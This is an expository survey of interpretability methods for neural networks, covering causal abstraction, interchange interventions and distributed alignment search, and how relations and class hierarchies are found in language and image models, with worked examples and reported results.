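Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes what a more complicated system computes. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) applies it to neural networks. The investigator proposes an algorithm and matches each of its variables to some part of the network. The algorithm is a correct description if changing a variable always affects the algorithm's answer in the same way that making the matching change in the network affects the network's answer.

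One example is a task from research on animal and infant cognition. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is "yes" if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. An obvious algorithm computes whether the first pair matches (B₁) and whether the second pair matches (B₂), then answers "yes" if B₁ = B₂.

Geiger and colleagues describe a small hand-built network that carries out this algorithm. It receives the shapes as numbers x₁ to x₄. The first two neurons of its first hidden layer compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁), which are both zero exactly when the first pair matches. Together these two neurons stand for B₁. The other two neurons do the same for the second pair and stand for B₂.

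An interchange intervention tests the match between B₁ and the first two neurons:

1. Run the network on a base input, such as (1, 1, 0, 1). The first pair matches and the second does not, so the answer is "no". The hidden layer's activation is (0, 0, 0, 1).
2. Run it on a source input, such as (1, 0, 0, 0), whose first pair does not match. The activation is (1, 0, 0, 0).
3. Copy the first two values from the source into the base, which gives (1, 0, 0, 1), and let the network finish.
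4. Compare the result with the algorithm. Neither pair now counts as matching, so the answer should be "yes".

The network does answer "yes". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network's answer matches the algorithm's. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that a perfect score for every variable means that every possible intervention has the same effect on the network as on the algorithm.

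The inert gender neuron fails this test, because copying its value from one sentence to another has no effect. But the test has limits. Both halves of the mixed activation come from real inputs, but the mixture may be one that no real input produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examines this problem. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions doesn't by itself show where in the network a variable lies. Showing that also requires each variable to have its own separate block of the network, as with B₁ and B₂ here.

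### Learning which part to swap

Trained networks rarely represent each variable in a separate group of neurons. When researchers trained a network on the task with pairs of shapes, they could not find groups of neurons that matched B₁ and B₂. After rotating the latent space, they found that each variable matched a set of directions.

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced, looks for those directions automatically. Let z be the base activation and z′ the source activation. DAS replaces z with

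z + WᵀW(z′ − z).

The k rows of the matrix W are unit vectors at right angles to one another. Multiplying z′ − z by W gives the difference between the two activations along each of these k directions. Multiplying those k numbers by Wᵀ turns them back into a vector in the latent space. The new activation therefore matches the source along the k directions and the base along every direction perpendicular to them.

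For example, let the base be z = (2, 1), the source be z′ = (5, 0), and W be the single direction (0.6, 0.8). The difference z′ − z is (3, −1), and its component along W is 1.8 − 0.8 = 1. DAS adds 1 × (0.6, 0.8) to the base, which gives (2.6, 1.8). The result has a component of 3 along W, the same as the source, and a component of 1 along the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6), the same as the base.

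To find W, the investigator makes many swaps and adjusts W in small steps, keeping the network's own weights fixed, until the network's answers agree with the algorithm's. Because this requires an algorithm to compare against, the method can test a concept that somebody proposes but can't suggest a new one. If k, the number of directions, equals the number of neurons, WᵀW(z′ − z) is z′ − z, and the swap replaces the whole activation. The output would then follow the source in every respect, which would not be evidence about any particular concept.

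Even a perfect score can be ambiguous. The 2023 paper found directions that perfectly matched a variable for whether one word's meaning entails another's. But the subspace formed by those directions broke down into parts that represented the identities of the individual words, which did not happen with a subspace for simple equality.

### Turning Amsterdam into a country

*Can LLMs Faithfully Solve Ontology Engineering Tasks?* (Zhang, Meroño-Peñuela and Simperl, 2026) applies interchange interventions to ontological knowledge in Qwen3, Alibaba's family of language models. Its benchmark, MIOE, has two tasks. In "instance of", the model names a class that a thing belongs to, which amounts to applying a concept. In "subclass of", the model names a broader class that includes a given one, which amounts to stating a simple assumption.

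In their main example, the base is Amsterdam, a city, and the source is Australia, a country. The investigators run the model on a prompt about Australia and copy part of its activation at the name into the activation for Amsterdam. If that part stands for the class and nothing else, two things should happen:

- The prompt "Amsterdam is an instance of" should now produce "country".
- The prompt "Amsterdam belongs to the country of" should still produce "Netherlands".

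The benchmark has a score for each requirement. Cause is the share of swaps after which the model gives the source's class. Iso is the share after which it still gives a correct answer about some other attribute of the base. Disentangle is the average of the two:

Disentangle = ½ (Cause + Iso).

Zhang and colleagues averaged Cause and Iso within each prompt template and then across templates, so that templates with many examples didn't dominate. They took the classes and facts from Wikidata, WordNet and schema.org, three public collections of structured knowledge, and added Wikipedia sentences that mention the same subjects.

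| | Instance of | Subclass of |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | 54 | 39 |
| Subjects | 1,099 | 1,113 |
| Attributes | 376 | 160 |
| Prompt templates | 4,288 | 2,095 |

When asked directly, the larger model, Qwen3-8B, gave an acceptable class for 94.7% of "instance of" prompts and 93.0% of "subclass of" prompts. The benchmark keeps only the prompts that the unmodified model answers correctly, so a swap that did nothing would leave every attribute intact and almost never produce the source's class. That gives baseline scores of 1 for Iso, close to 0 for Cause and about 0.5 for Disentangle.

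The researchers compared several ways of choosing what to copy. One method copies selected features of a sparse autoencoder, another, differential binary masking (DBM), copies selected neurons, and DAS copies a learned subspace. The standard versions of DBM and DAS learn only to change the class, while the multi-task versions also learn to preserve other attributes. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B on subjects not used in training.

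| Method | Instance of: Cause | Iso | Disentangle | Subclass of: Cause | Iso | Disentangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.472 | 0.352 | 0.412 | 0.584 | 0.210 | 0.397 |
| DBM | 0.441 | 0.409 | 0.425 | 0.528 | 0.334 | 0.431 |
| Multi-task DBM | 0.418 | 0.469 | 0.443 | 0.491 | 0.389 | 0.440 |
| DAS | 0.589 | 0.579 | 0.584 | 0.509 | 0.483 | 0.496 |
| Multi-task DAS | 0.527 | 0.658 | 0.592 | 0.496 | 0.530 | 0.513 |
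| Best over four layers | 0.577 | 0.756 | 0.667 | 0.537 | 0.593 | 0.565 |

The class is clearly steerable, since most methods could change it in about half of all cases, but it is not cleanly separable. On "subclass of", the best single-layer Disentangle score is barely above that of doing nothing, because the swap spoiled nearly half of the other answers. Even the swap with the best "instance of" result spoiled about a quarter. The autoencoder scores are below 0.5 on both tasks. This may be partly due to reconstruction errors rather than the selected features, since the method replaces the activation with the autoencoder's approximate reconstruction, and errors in it can also spoil an answer.

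The size of the swapped part is further evidence for this. The best single-layer results used 2,048 of the 4,096 directions, half of the layer's latent space. Spreading the swap over adjacent layers helped partly by allowing more directions, but it also helped when the total was fixed. With 1,024 directions in total on "instance of", four layers of 256 did better than two layers of 512 (0.660 against 0.643 for DAS). The best four-layer results used 512 directions per layer, with standard DAS on "instance of" and multi-task DAS on "subclass of".

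Several checks suggest that the effects don't depend on the particular training examples. On new prompt templates, single-layer multi-task DAS scored 0.587 and 0.542, close to its scores on new subjects. The methods also ranked in the same order on the smaller model, Qwen3-4B. Cause was low in the earliest layers and usually peaked around the middle of the network. In late layers, Iso was often high while Cause was very low, so those swaps may have preserved the attributes only because they had little effect on anything.

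Airports, countries, currencies and universities were relatively easy classes, and bodies of water, geographical features, food, biological processes and materials were hard. Zhang and colleagues note that the easy classes have regular attributes (a currency has an issuer and a symbol), while the hard ones are broad or mixed. Scores also depended on the direction of the swap. Changing the class from academic journal to animal scored 0.742, but the reverse scored 0.194.

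They offer two explanations for the incomplete separation. The model may store a thing's class in a distributed form, entangled with other information about that kind of thing. Or the class may be separable, but current search methods may be too imprecise to isolate it. The benchmark can't show which explanation is correct, although the gains from using several layers show that at least some of the failure came from the method.

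If the entanglement is real, it isn't necessarily a defect. Iso treats a thing's class and its other attributes as independent, but some of an ontology's assumptions connect them. For example, a city belongs to a country, but a country generally doesn't belong to another country. It would make sense for a model using this rule to change its answer about which country Amsterdam belongs to once Amsterdam counted as a country. A low Iso score could then mean that the model applies a complex assumption, which the benchmark would count as an error.

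### Maps flexible enough to fit anything

DAS can only swap flat subspaces. A more general method uses an alignment map φ, which can be any invertible function. The investigator applies φ to both activations, swaps some of the resulting numbers, and applies the inverse of φ to return to the network's latent space. With a more flexible φ, the investigator can find variables that the network stores in curved or otherwise complicated ways.

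Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on φ the test is uninformative, because under their assumptions any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it. The two main assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations in every layer, and that for every possible output, each layer has some activation that leads to it. The proof also requires that the inputs are countable and that the algorithm's steps fit the order of the layers.

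These conditions are enough because the activation identifies the input, so φ can compute the value the algorithm's variable would have. Every output also has an activation that leads to it, so the inverse of φ can return one that produces the answer the algorithm requires. The algorithm then runs inside φ, and the network only supplies the input and reads out the result. A flexible probe that learns to compute the labels itself has the same fault.

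The problem also arises in practice. One task in the 2025 paper was to complete sentences in which two people, say Juana and Kristi, find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm has a single variable, which records the order of the names. With a small neural network as φ, the researchers matched this algorithm perfectly to untrained Pythia language models with random weights. They also matched it, less accurately, to the two smallest trained models, which never learn the task. The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, and none of these models do.

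Flexible maps also removed evidence about where the network kept its variables. In a network trained to compare pairs, linear maps matched the algorithm well in the early layers and much worse in the third, while flexible maps matched it almost perfectly in every layer. Flexible maps still failed for an algorithm whose only variable is a copy of the first input. Accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map, probably because even the most flexible φ was too small.

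### Restricting the map and testing it on new cases

One reply is to limit φ. In Geiger and colleagues' definition, a network implements an algorithm only relative to a suitable class of maps. Linear maps are the usual choice, and a sensible one, because the next layer starts by taking weighted sums of the activations, so anything a linear map can find is easy for the rest of the network to extract. In 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no variable in a pretrained large language model that required a non-linear map. The ring of weekdays from the previous section doesn't require one either, because it lies in a plane and W can have two rows.

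But allowing only linear maps assumes something about how networks store information, and that assumption can be wrong. Researchers have found small networks that repeat a sequence of symbols by storing each symbol as a direction and its position as a length, and no linear map separates the two. An investigator must therefore either allow only linear maps and miss such variables, or allow any map and find variables that aren't there, which is the dilemma in the title of the 2025 paper. In its experiments, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own ability during training, while flexible maps scored almost perfectly throughout. The researchers saw this as suggestive support for linear maps but could not turn it into a formal argument. They also note that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so even these may partly learn the task.

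Another reply is to test the map on new cases. The theorem shows only that a matching φ exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on other inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained φ on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with a different set, it failed. That supports the reply, but the perfect scores on untrained models had also come from held-out sentences that reused familiar names. The test examples must therefore differ from the training examples in a way that memorized details can't cover. Running the same search on an untrained network is another useful check, since a method that succeeds there can't be measuring what the network has learned.

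Geiger and colleagues also draw on a criterion from the philosophy of representation. Part of a network represents something only if the part carries information about that thing, the network uses the information, and the part can misrepresent the thing. Suppose the two neurons for B₁ sometimes took the values for "match" when the shapes differed. If the network then gave the wrong answer on exactly those inputs, this would be good evidence that it relies on the variable, and the investigator could check this without swapping anything.

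### Linear maps can mislead too

Restricting φ to linear maps does not remove the problem entirely, as the inert gender neuron shows. Suppose that it outputs −3 for "the man" and 3 for "the woman". Suppose also that another direction in the same layer controls the verb, with negative values giving "is" and positive values giving "are". Both subjects are singular, so their activations along these two directions are

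man: (−3, −1),  woman: (3, −1).

Now DAS swaps the diagonal direction W = (0.71, 0.71), with "the man" as the base and "the woman" as the source. The source minus the base is (6, 0). The part of this difference along the diagonal is (3, 3), and adding that to the base gives (0, 2). The second number is now positive, so the model continues "the man" with "are".

An investigator could conclude from the swap that the model chooses between "is" and "are" by the subject's gender, which the undisturbed model never does. The swap moved a difference from a direction that only distinguishes the inputs into one that controls the output. *Parasite Features* calls variables that arise this way parasite features, and proves that linear maps can produce them whenever the two groups of inputs are far enough apart and the inputs within each group are close enough together. A concept can therefore be readable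 and appear steerable without the network using it.

The researchers found the same effect in real models. In Pythia-1b, a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation made the subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural. A more plausible variable, whether to carry a one, turned up in Llama 3.1 8B, which adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy. For example, 27 + 64 = 91 needs a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 doesn't, so copying the variable from the second sum into the first should change the answer to 81. Using the same kind of map, the researchers found a plane in layer 20 where such swaps worked well. But when they deleted that plane from the activations, the model still got 98.8% of sums right, compared with about 99.1% after they deleted random planes. They consider such a small drop strong evidence that the model doesn't use the plane, but not proof, because language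 models can sometimes compensate for missing parts.

Another clue is the angle between the direction that separates the inputs and the direction that changes the output. In both misleading cases, the two directions were at right angles. For agreement in number between subjects and verbs, which the model does compute, they could be aligned.

MIOE's scores do not rule out such variables. A swap could carry the difference between a city and a country into a direction that merely controls the answer, without changing any other answers. It would earn a perfect Disentangle score even if the model normally computed its answer another way. The results for Qwen3 show that a thing's class is steerable. Showing that the model uses the subspaces DAS found would also require deleting them and checking whether its answers about classes get worse.

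## Relations between things: how a network might represent them

A relation is a predicate on ordered pairs, unlike a property such as being a city, which applies to one thing. So BelongsTo(Amsterdam, Netherlands) can be true while BelongsTo(Netherlands, Amsterdam) is false. To find a relation in a network, an investigator needs something in the activations or weights that distinguishes the pairs for which it holds from the pairs for which it doesn't. For BelongsTo, this must distinguish (Amsterdam, Netherlands) from the same pair in reverse.

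### What similarity leaves out

Similarity is the easiest relation to extract, because an investigator can measure the distance between any two vectors in a latent space. They can pick a threshold, say 0.1, and call two things similar when the distance between their vectors is below it. With the embeddings from the first section, this makes SimilarTo(cat, dog) true and SimilarTo(cat, frog) false.

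The result does not show whether the network groups cats and dogs by fur, by size or by the sofas they lie on. An investigator could measure similarity in colour by measuring distance only along the directions that encode colour, but would have to find those directions first.

A relation that holds whenever two things are within some distance of each other is also symmetric, and it relates everything to itself. LeftOf, FatherOf and CapitalOf have neither property, so no threshold on distance can represent them.

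Subtraction depends on order, because b − a points the opposite way from a − b. A relation could therefore be a fixed step v from each subject s to its object o, so that o ≈ s + v, as in the step from "queen" to "king". But adding the same step to two distant points leaves them just as far apart, so if v led from both Lyon and Marseille to France, the two cities would need nearly the same vector.

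### A map from subject to object

Multiplying by a matrix before adding the step removes that restriction. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether language models carry relations in this way. Take the prompt "Miles Davis plays the". Let s be the activation at the last word of the subject in a middle layer, and o the last-layer activation from which the model reads off the next word, "trumpet". The layers in between compute some complicated function F, with o = F(s). The researchers approximated it as follows:

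1. They chose eight subjects whose objects they knew, such as musicians and their instruments.
2. For each subject they computed the Jacobian J of F, a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th number in o changes with the j-th number in s.
3. They averaged the eight Jacobians to get W, and the eight values of F(s) − Js to get b.
4. They multiplied W by a constant β greater than 1, because W alone understated how much o changes.

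The result is o ≈ βWs + b. A one-dimensional example shows when this works. If F(s) = s², the slope at s = 3 is 6, and b is 9 − 18 = −9. The approximation 6s − 9 gives 9.6 at s = 3.1, where the true value is 9.61, but 27 at s = 6, where the true value is 36. One W and one b can work for all musicians only if F is nearly linear over the region where their activations lie. Unlike a probe, W is computed from the network's derivatives without training, so it cannot memorize labels.

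The team tested 47 relations on GPT-J, a language model from 2021, using only facts that the model got right. They counted the map as faithful when it gave the same next word as the full model. For 48% of the relations, the map was faithful for most subjects. It did badly when the answers were names of people or companies. For example, GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method matched its answers more than 6% of the time.

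The researchers steered the model by running the map backwards. They calculated what change in s should turn "trumpet" into "guitar" and applied it to the activation for Miles Davis. For selected relations, such edits worked as well as replacing s with the activation of a subject who plays the guitar. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (Valer, Gresele and colleagues, 2026) used a different kind of probe and again found linear structure in several cases. Rewording the question had only a slight effect.

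### Whether the map is specific to its relation

Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, tested whether a map for one relation also works on others. They fitted a map for each of 79 relations and applied every map to the subjects of all the other relations. Many maps were interchangeable. Three of the relations linked occupations, personal characteristics and university degrees to a gender, and the map for each scored around 0.65 on the other two. The occupations map even scored higher on characteristics than the characteristics map did. Maps that led to a country formed another such group, and scores were zero between groups with nothing in common.

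Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps extract coarse properties, such as "the country of X", rather than separate relations. Fixing the second argument of a relation leaves a one-place predicate, just like a concept. For example, IsInCountry(x, France) is true or false of x alone. A map that extracts "French" from a city, a dish or a landmark may be detecting that concept without distinguishing "is the capital of" from "is a traditional dish of".

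In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) looked at the two parts of the map separately. For 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, they fitted one map for the capital and another for the largest city. Then they combined the b of one map with the βWs of the other. They did the same for 24 athletes, using each athlete's sport and position. The table gives the number of correct answers.

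| Relation | Subjects | Its own b and W | Its own b, the other relation's W | b alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital city | 22 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Largest city | 22 | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| Position in the sport | 24 | 19 | 21 | 7 |
| Sport | 24 | 22 | 21 | 6 |

When the matrix W in the capital-city map was replaced with the one for largest cities, the map still produced 12 capitals. The constant b therefore seems to determine which relation the map computes, while W supplies information about the subject that several relations use.

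This also changes the explanation of why some relations are linear and others are not. On OLMo-3-7B, an open model, a map for capital cities agreed with the model 87.5% of the time, and a map for people's fathers agreed 7.5% of the time. Rohweder and colleagues tried to predict such differences without using the relation. They used the neutral prompt "{} is known for" to estimate what the model was likely to produce about each subject, then checked how high the model's eventual answer ranked in that estimate. Across 28 relations, this ranking correlated with the faithfulness of the maps at 0.74. On six other models the correlation was between 0.43 and 0.69. A relation looks linear largely when the subject's name alone already makes the answer likely. The number of possible answers also matters. Maps from first names to genders, which have only two possible answers, did better than predicted,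 and maps to fathers, which have hundreds, did worse.

Some of the scores are less impressive than they look, because both Hernandez and colleagues and Rohweder and colleagues compared only the first word or word fragment of each answer. When asked where 91 people had studied, OLMo began its answer with "University" for 54 of them, so a map that produced "University" for everyone would have scored 59%.

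### Which attribute belongs to which thing

A map of this kind can only return what the model has already learned about a subject. It can't explain how a model follows a text about people it has never met:

*Alice's home is the capital of France, and Bob's is the capital of Thailand.*

A good model answers "Bangkok" when asked which city Bob lives in. To do so, it has to record which country goes with which person. Researchers call this binding. Recognizing the two names and the two countries is not enough, because the same four concepts would be present if Alice and Bob swapped countries. In Guarino's terms, the particular pairs belong to the changing knowledge base, and the ontology contains only the relation they are instances of.

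Suppose a text says that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes that the model gives Alice and France one label and Bob and Thailand another, and answers a question about Bob by finding the country whose label matches his. Feng and Steinhardt tested this on Meta's LLaMA 30B with interchange interventions, which copy activations from one text into another. If the first pair in a second text is Carol and Italy, copying the activation at "Italy" over the one at "France" should place Alice in Rome and leave Bob in Bangkok. Swaps of this type had the predicted effect. When they also copied the activation at "Carol" over the one at "Alice", a question about Carol led to Rome, while a question about Alice produced a nearly even spread of answers.

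They then changed the labels and left the names and countries alone. If the parts simply add up, the activation at the first country is

a(France) + b₁,

where a(France) stands for the country and b₁ is the first label. The activation at the second is a(Thailand) + b₂. Averaging over many texts and subtracting gives an estimate of b₂ − b₁. Adding this difference at "France" and subtracting it at "Thailand" should exchange the labels, so that Alice lives in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. The table shows how often the model still gave the original answers.

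| Labels exchanged on | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| The countries | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| The people | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Swapping the labels on both sides restored the original answers, as expected if only the match between labels matters. Random vectors used instead of the estimated difference had almost no effect.

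Feng and Steinhardt found the same mechanism in every sufficiently large model of the Pythia and LLaMA families, and labels from one task also worked in others. A label thus seems to show that two things are related but not how, and the relation, such as living somewhere or owning something, must come from another part of the activations. They also found a question-answering task that the model solved differently, so the mechanism is not universal.

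### More than one way to look up a pair

With only two or three pairs, a model can get by with labels that amount to "first" and "second". Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, asked what happens with longer lists. Their examples work like this. The original text states that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. A second text states that Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asks what Ann loves. The researchers copied the activation at the end of the second question into the first. The new answer depends on what that activation contains:

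- "Jam" means that it contains a position. Ann comes second in the second text, and the second pair in the original is Joe and jam.
- "Ale" means that it contains the name Ann, whose drink in the original is ale.
- "Pie" means that it contains a pointer to the answer itself.

All three mechanisms occurred in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In a small Gemma model given twenty groups of items, position determined the answer near the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, where the model confused neighbouring groups, position accounted for only about 20% of the answers, and the other two mechanisms had more influence. A description combining all three agreed 95% with the model's next-word predictions.

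These results refine the earlier account. Feng and Steinhardt found that moving an item's activation to another place in the text changed little, but their labels could still encode the order of the pairs. For an ontology, this implies that a relation a person would write as one predicate, Loves(x, y), can depend on several mechanisms in the network, and one of these can fail while the others work.

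### When a relation works in only one direction

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reported that models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (Lin, Fu and colleagues, 2024) explains that the test used invented celebrities so that no model could have seen them before. For some of these celebrities, the training sentences always put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". A model trained on such sentences can complete them but has trouble naming the director when given the film.

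A person would treat the two directions as one fact. In an ontology, either a single relation covers both, or there are two relations and a complex assumption that links them:

∀x ∀y (DirectorOf(x, y) ↔ DirectedBy(y, x)).

One reading of the failure is that the network has two separate relations and lacks the assumption that each implies the other. This fits how language models learn. Training on the sentence about Daphne Barrington makes the film's title more likely after her name, but nothing in the procedure makes her name more likely after the title. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) attributes the failure partly to this training objective.

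The other reading is that the network has stored the fact once but can retrieve it in only one direction. Lin and colleagues report that models that fail an open question can still pick the right name from a list. Models can also answer in both directions when the fact is in the prompt. Gur-Arieh and colleagues could ask either what Ann loves or who loves pie. Even then, the two questions need different mechanisms. A language model processes text from left to right, so the activation at "Ann" can't contain "pie", which comes later. The model therefore needs the pointer to answer "Who loves pie?"

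In *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained small models in which the two possibilities can be told apart. The training text described 1,000 invented families in terms of eight relations, such as husband, father and son. For half of the families, it left out who was whose father or mother, which the models had to infer from facts such as who was whose son. They trained 27 models that differed in random seed and weight decay, a setting that pulls weights towards zero during training. All the models learned the training facts perfectly, but those with weak decay consistently failed on the missing facts. With stronger decay, some still failed and others were almost always right.

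The team then compared a successful model with a failed one, using a probe that gives each pair of people a score,

f(s, o) = sᵀMo,

with one matrix M per relation. Let Ann be (1, 0) and Bob (0, 1), and let M have the rows (0, 1) and (0, 0). Then f(Ann, Bob) is 1 and f(Bob, Ann) is 0, so M can express that Bob is Ann's husband and not the reverse. Swapping the rows and columns of M gives its transpose Mᵀ, which has the opposite scores and so expresses "wife". One matrix therefore covers both directions. A map from subject to object generally can't do this, because many subjects may share an object, and the way back from France to a particular city is lost.

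In the successful model, this probe was more than 95% accurate in the middle layers, and the transposed matrix for "husband" did identify wives. In the failed model, the probe's accuracy stayed near the one-third expected from guessing. Kim and colleagues also edited individual marriages. Replacing a woman's husband worked in both models, but the new husband's wife and children changed to match only in the successful one. If changing "husband" also changes "wife", the model treats them as one relation or as two linked ones. If not, it treats them as separate. By this measure, the two models differed even though their training was nearly the same.

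It is less clear which kind current commercial models are. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues reported in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) that the failure persists after training on trillions of words and word fragments, because most facts are rare. They reduced it by also training on reversed text that keeps names intact, which supplies the missing direction instead of teaching the model to infer it. Kim and colleagues did not check whether large pretrained models have the structure they found, and none of these experiments covers the leading models of 2026. Asking such a model about well-known people would not show whether it can infer the reverse of a fact, because its training text may contain the fact in both orders. A fair test requires new facts that the model learns in one order only.

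### Relations in image networks

In pictures, the relations of interest are often spatial or between parts and wholes. In his doctoral thesis, *Understanding Deep Representations in CNNs from Concepts to Relations to Rules*, Ferreira dos Santos (2025) tried to find them in ResNet-152, an image classifier. He began with 162 concepts that an existing method had matched to individual filters, which are groups of neurons that respond to the same pattern anywhere in a picture. He took the ten most important concepts for each picture and for each class of pictures, and looked up every pair in a large public graph of common-sense knowledge. If the graph linked the two concepts, that link became a candidate relation, such as "wheel is part of bicycle".

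He checked the candidates against Visual Genome, a collection of photographs in which people have marked and named relations between objects. He cut out the regions labelled with a candidate relation and ran them through the network. If the filters for both concepts were among the ten most active, he counted the relation as learned. The names in the two collections often differ, so he also tried a looser matching of names. The table gives the results for two sets of pictures, Action40 (people in everyday activities) and CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles).

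| Pictures | Candidates from | Candidate relations | Confirmed, exact names | Confirmed, looser names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action40 | Classes | 339 | 7 | 51 |
| Action40 | Single pictures | 2,495 | 23 | 166 |
| CIFAR-10 | Classes | 137 | 1 | 15 |
| CIFAR-10 | Single pictures | 2,176 | 23 | 118 |

Requiring more than one confirmation left 8% of the class candidates for Action40 and 2% of those for CIFAR-10. One photograph of a person repairing a vehicle had 30 candidates, including "person next to a motorbike", but only "person has a hand" and "wheel is part of a bicycle" passed the check.

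Even the relations that passed may not be in the network. The check shows only that the network detects a wheel and a bicycle in the same region, which it could do without representing how they are connected. The reversed relation, "bicycle is part of a wheel", would activate the same two filters. The names of the relations come entirely from the graph and the human labels, and some of the graph's links, such as "is a", are assumptions about concepts rather than relations between things. Ferreira dos Santos himself notes that "is part of" has no visual counterpart to look for directly. A stronger check would include pictures in which both objects appear but the relation fails, such as a loose wheel leaning against a complete bicycle, and would test whether the activations differ from those for pictures in which the relation holds.

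## Class hierarchies read from distances between embeddings

Distances between embeddings are symmetric, so they can't show by themselves that cat belongs inside mammal and not the reverse. Hierarchical clustering avoids this problem by starting from specific classes, grouping the closest ones, and treating each group as a parent class, which includes its members by construction. Keser and colleagues used it in 2024 for the third of their four steps, finding the simple assumptions. But clustering produces a tree from any set of points, even random ones, so the tree is a hypothesis about the network that still needs testing.

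### Classifying pictures by distance

Most of this research uses CLIP or similar networks. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduces CLIP and describes its training on 400 million pairs of pictures and texts from the internet. Training moves each picture's embedding towards the embedding of its own text and away from the embeddings of other texts.

CLIP can then sort pictures into classes it was never specifically trained to recognize, which is called zero-shot classification. An investigator writes a label for each class, such as "a photo of a cat", and gives each picture the label whose embedding is closest to the picture's embedding. *Multimodal Foundation Models* (2023) describes this as turning classification into retrieval. The procedure compares the picture with every leaf class at once. It doesn't classify something as an animal before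 classifying it as a cat, so any tree comes from the investigator.

### Building and naming the tree

Wan, Dunlap and colleagues (2020), in *NBDT*, built trees by clustering the weights in the output layer of ordinary image classifiers. Keser and colleagues applied the idea to CLIP's embeddings, and Schwalbe and colleagues developed it further in 2026. The procedure for CLIP is to

1. embed each leaf class, by averaging the embeddings of texts that describe it or pictures that show it;
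2. merge the two closest classes or groups, and repeat until only one group is left;
3. give each group the average of its children's embeddings;
4. name each group after the closest entry in a concept bank, a list of candidate words that the network also embeds.

Suppose that five classes have embeddings of length 1 in a plane, at these angles: cat 10°, dog 20°, frog 45°, truck 100° and ship 115°. The cosine distance between two such vectors is one minus the cosine of the angle between them. The clustering then runs as follows:

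- Cat and dog are 10° apart, a distance of 0.015, so they merge first. Their parent lies at 15°.
- Truck and ship are 15° apart, a distance of 0.034. Their parent, vehicles, lies at 107.5°.
- Frog's average distance is 0.14 to cat and dog and 0.54 to truck and ship, so it joins cat and dog. The new parent, animals, lies halfway between 15° and 45°, at 30°.
- Animals and vehicles merge into the root.

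This is the 2026 version, which averages a parent's direct children, so frog has as much weight as cat and dog together. Wan and colleagues averaged all the leaves below a parent, which would put animals at about 25°.

To name the parents, the 2024 method collects candidates that ConceptNet, a public graph of common-sense knowledge, links to the leaves by relations such as "is a", "part of" and "has property". The 2026 method searches the nouns and adjectives of WordNet and uses each name only once. For example, if the bank contains "mammal" at 8° and "animal" at 21°, "animal" is the closest name to both the parent at 15° and the parent at 30°. Only one parent can have it, so the method chooses the assignment with the smallest total distance, which gives "mammal" to the parent of cat and dog and "animal" to the parent of the larger group.

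The closest entry can still be a poor name. In one tree from SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, the parent of bird and deer was named "avifaunal", which means relating to birds. Wan and colleagues proposed testing a name on classes that were not used to build the tree. One of their trees seemed to divide animals from vehicles at the root, and 80–95% of pictures of unfamiliar animals and vehicles went to the expected side. The test can also reveal that a group has a different meaning from the expected one. In another example, 88% of seashore pictures went to a group that Wan and colleagues describe as vehicles with blue surroundings.

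### Descending the tree

The tree also gives another way to classify a picture. The investigator starts at the root, moves to the child closest to the picture's embedding, and repeats this until they reach a leaf.

In the example, the nearest leaf to a picture at 70° is frog, 25° away, followed by truck at 30°. At the root, however, the picture is 40° from animals and 37.5° from vehicles, so the descent goes to vehicles and then to truck. This happens because frog is at the edge of its group, and the average for animals is much closer to cat and dog than to frog. Direct classification switches from frog to truck at 72.5°, but the tree switches at 68.75°, so the two methods disagree on every picture between those angles.

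Schwalbe and colleagues point out that descending the tree can give a better answer than choosing the closest leaf. For example, if the leaves include many animals and few vehicles, a picture of a coach might be closest to horse. A descent that first chooses vehicles gets the broader class right, even though coach isn't one of the leaves.

If the tree is meant to describe the network, though, disagreement between the two counts against the tree. Both papers measure faithfulness, which Keser and colleagues call fidelity, as the accuracy of classifying by descending the tree divided by the accuracy of direct classification.

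### What the method assumes

The table lists what has to be true for the method to work, based on the assumptions in the 2024 and 2026 papers.

| Assumption | Why the method needs it | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| A text and a picture of the same thing have similar embeddings | Words can stand in for pictures | A tree built from words describes the network's arrangement of words, not pictures |
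| One vector can represent a leaf class | Clustering needs a point for each class | The average may fall between subgroups and match none of them |
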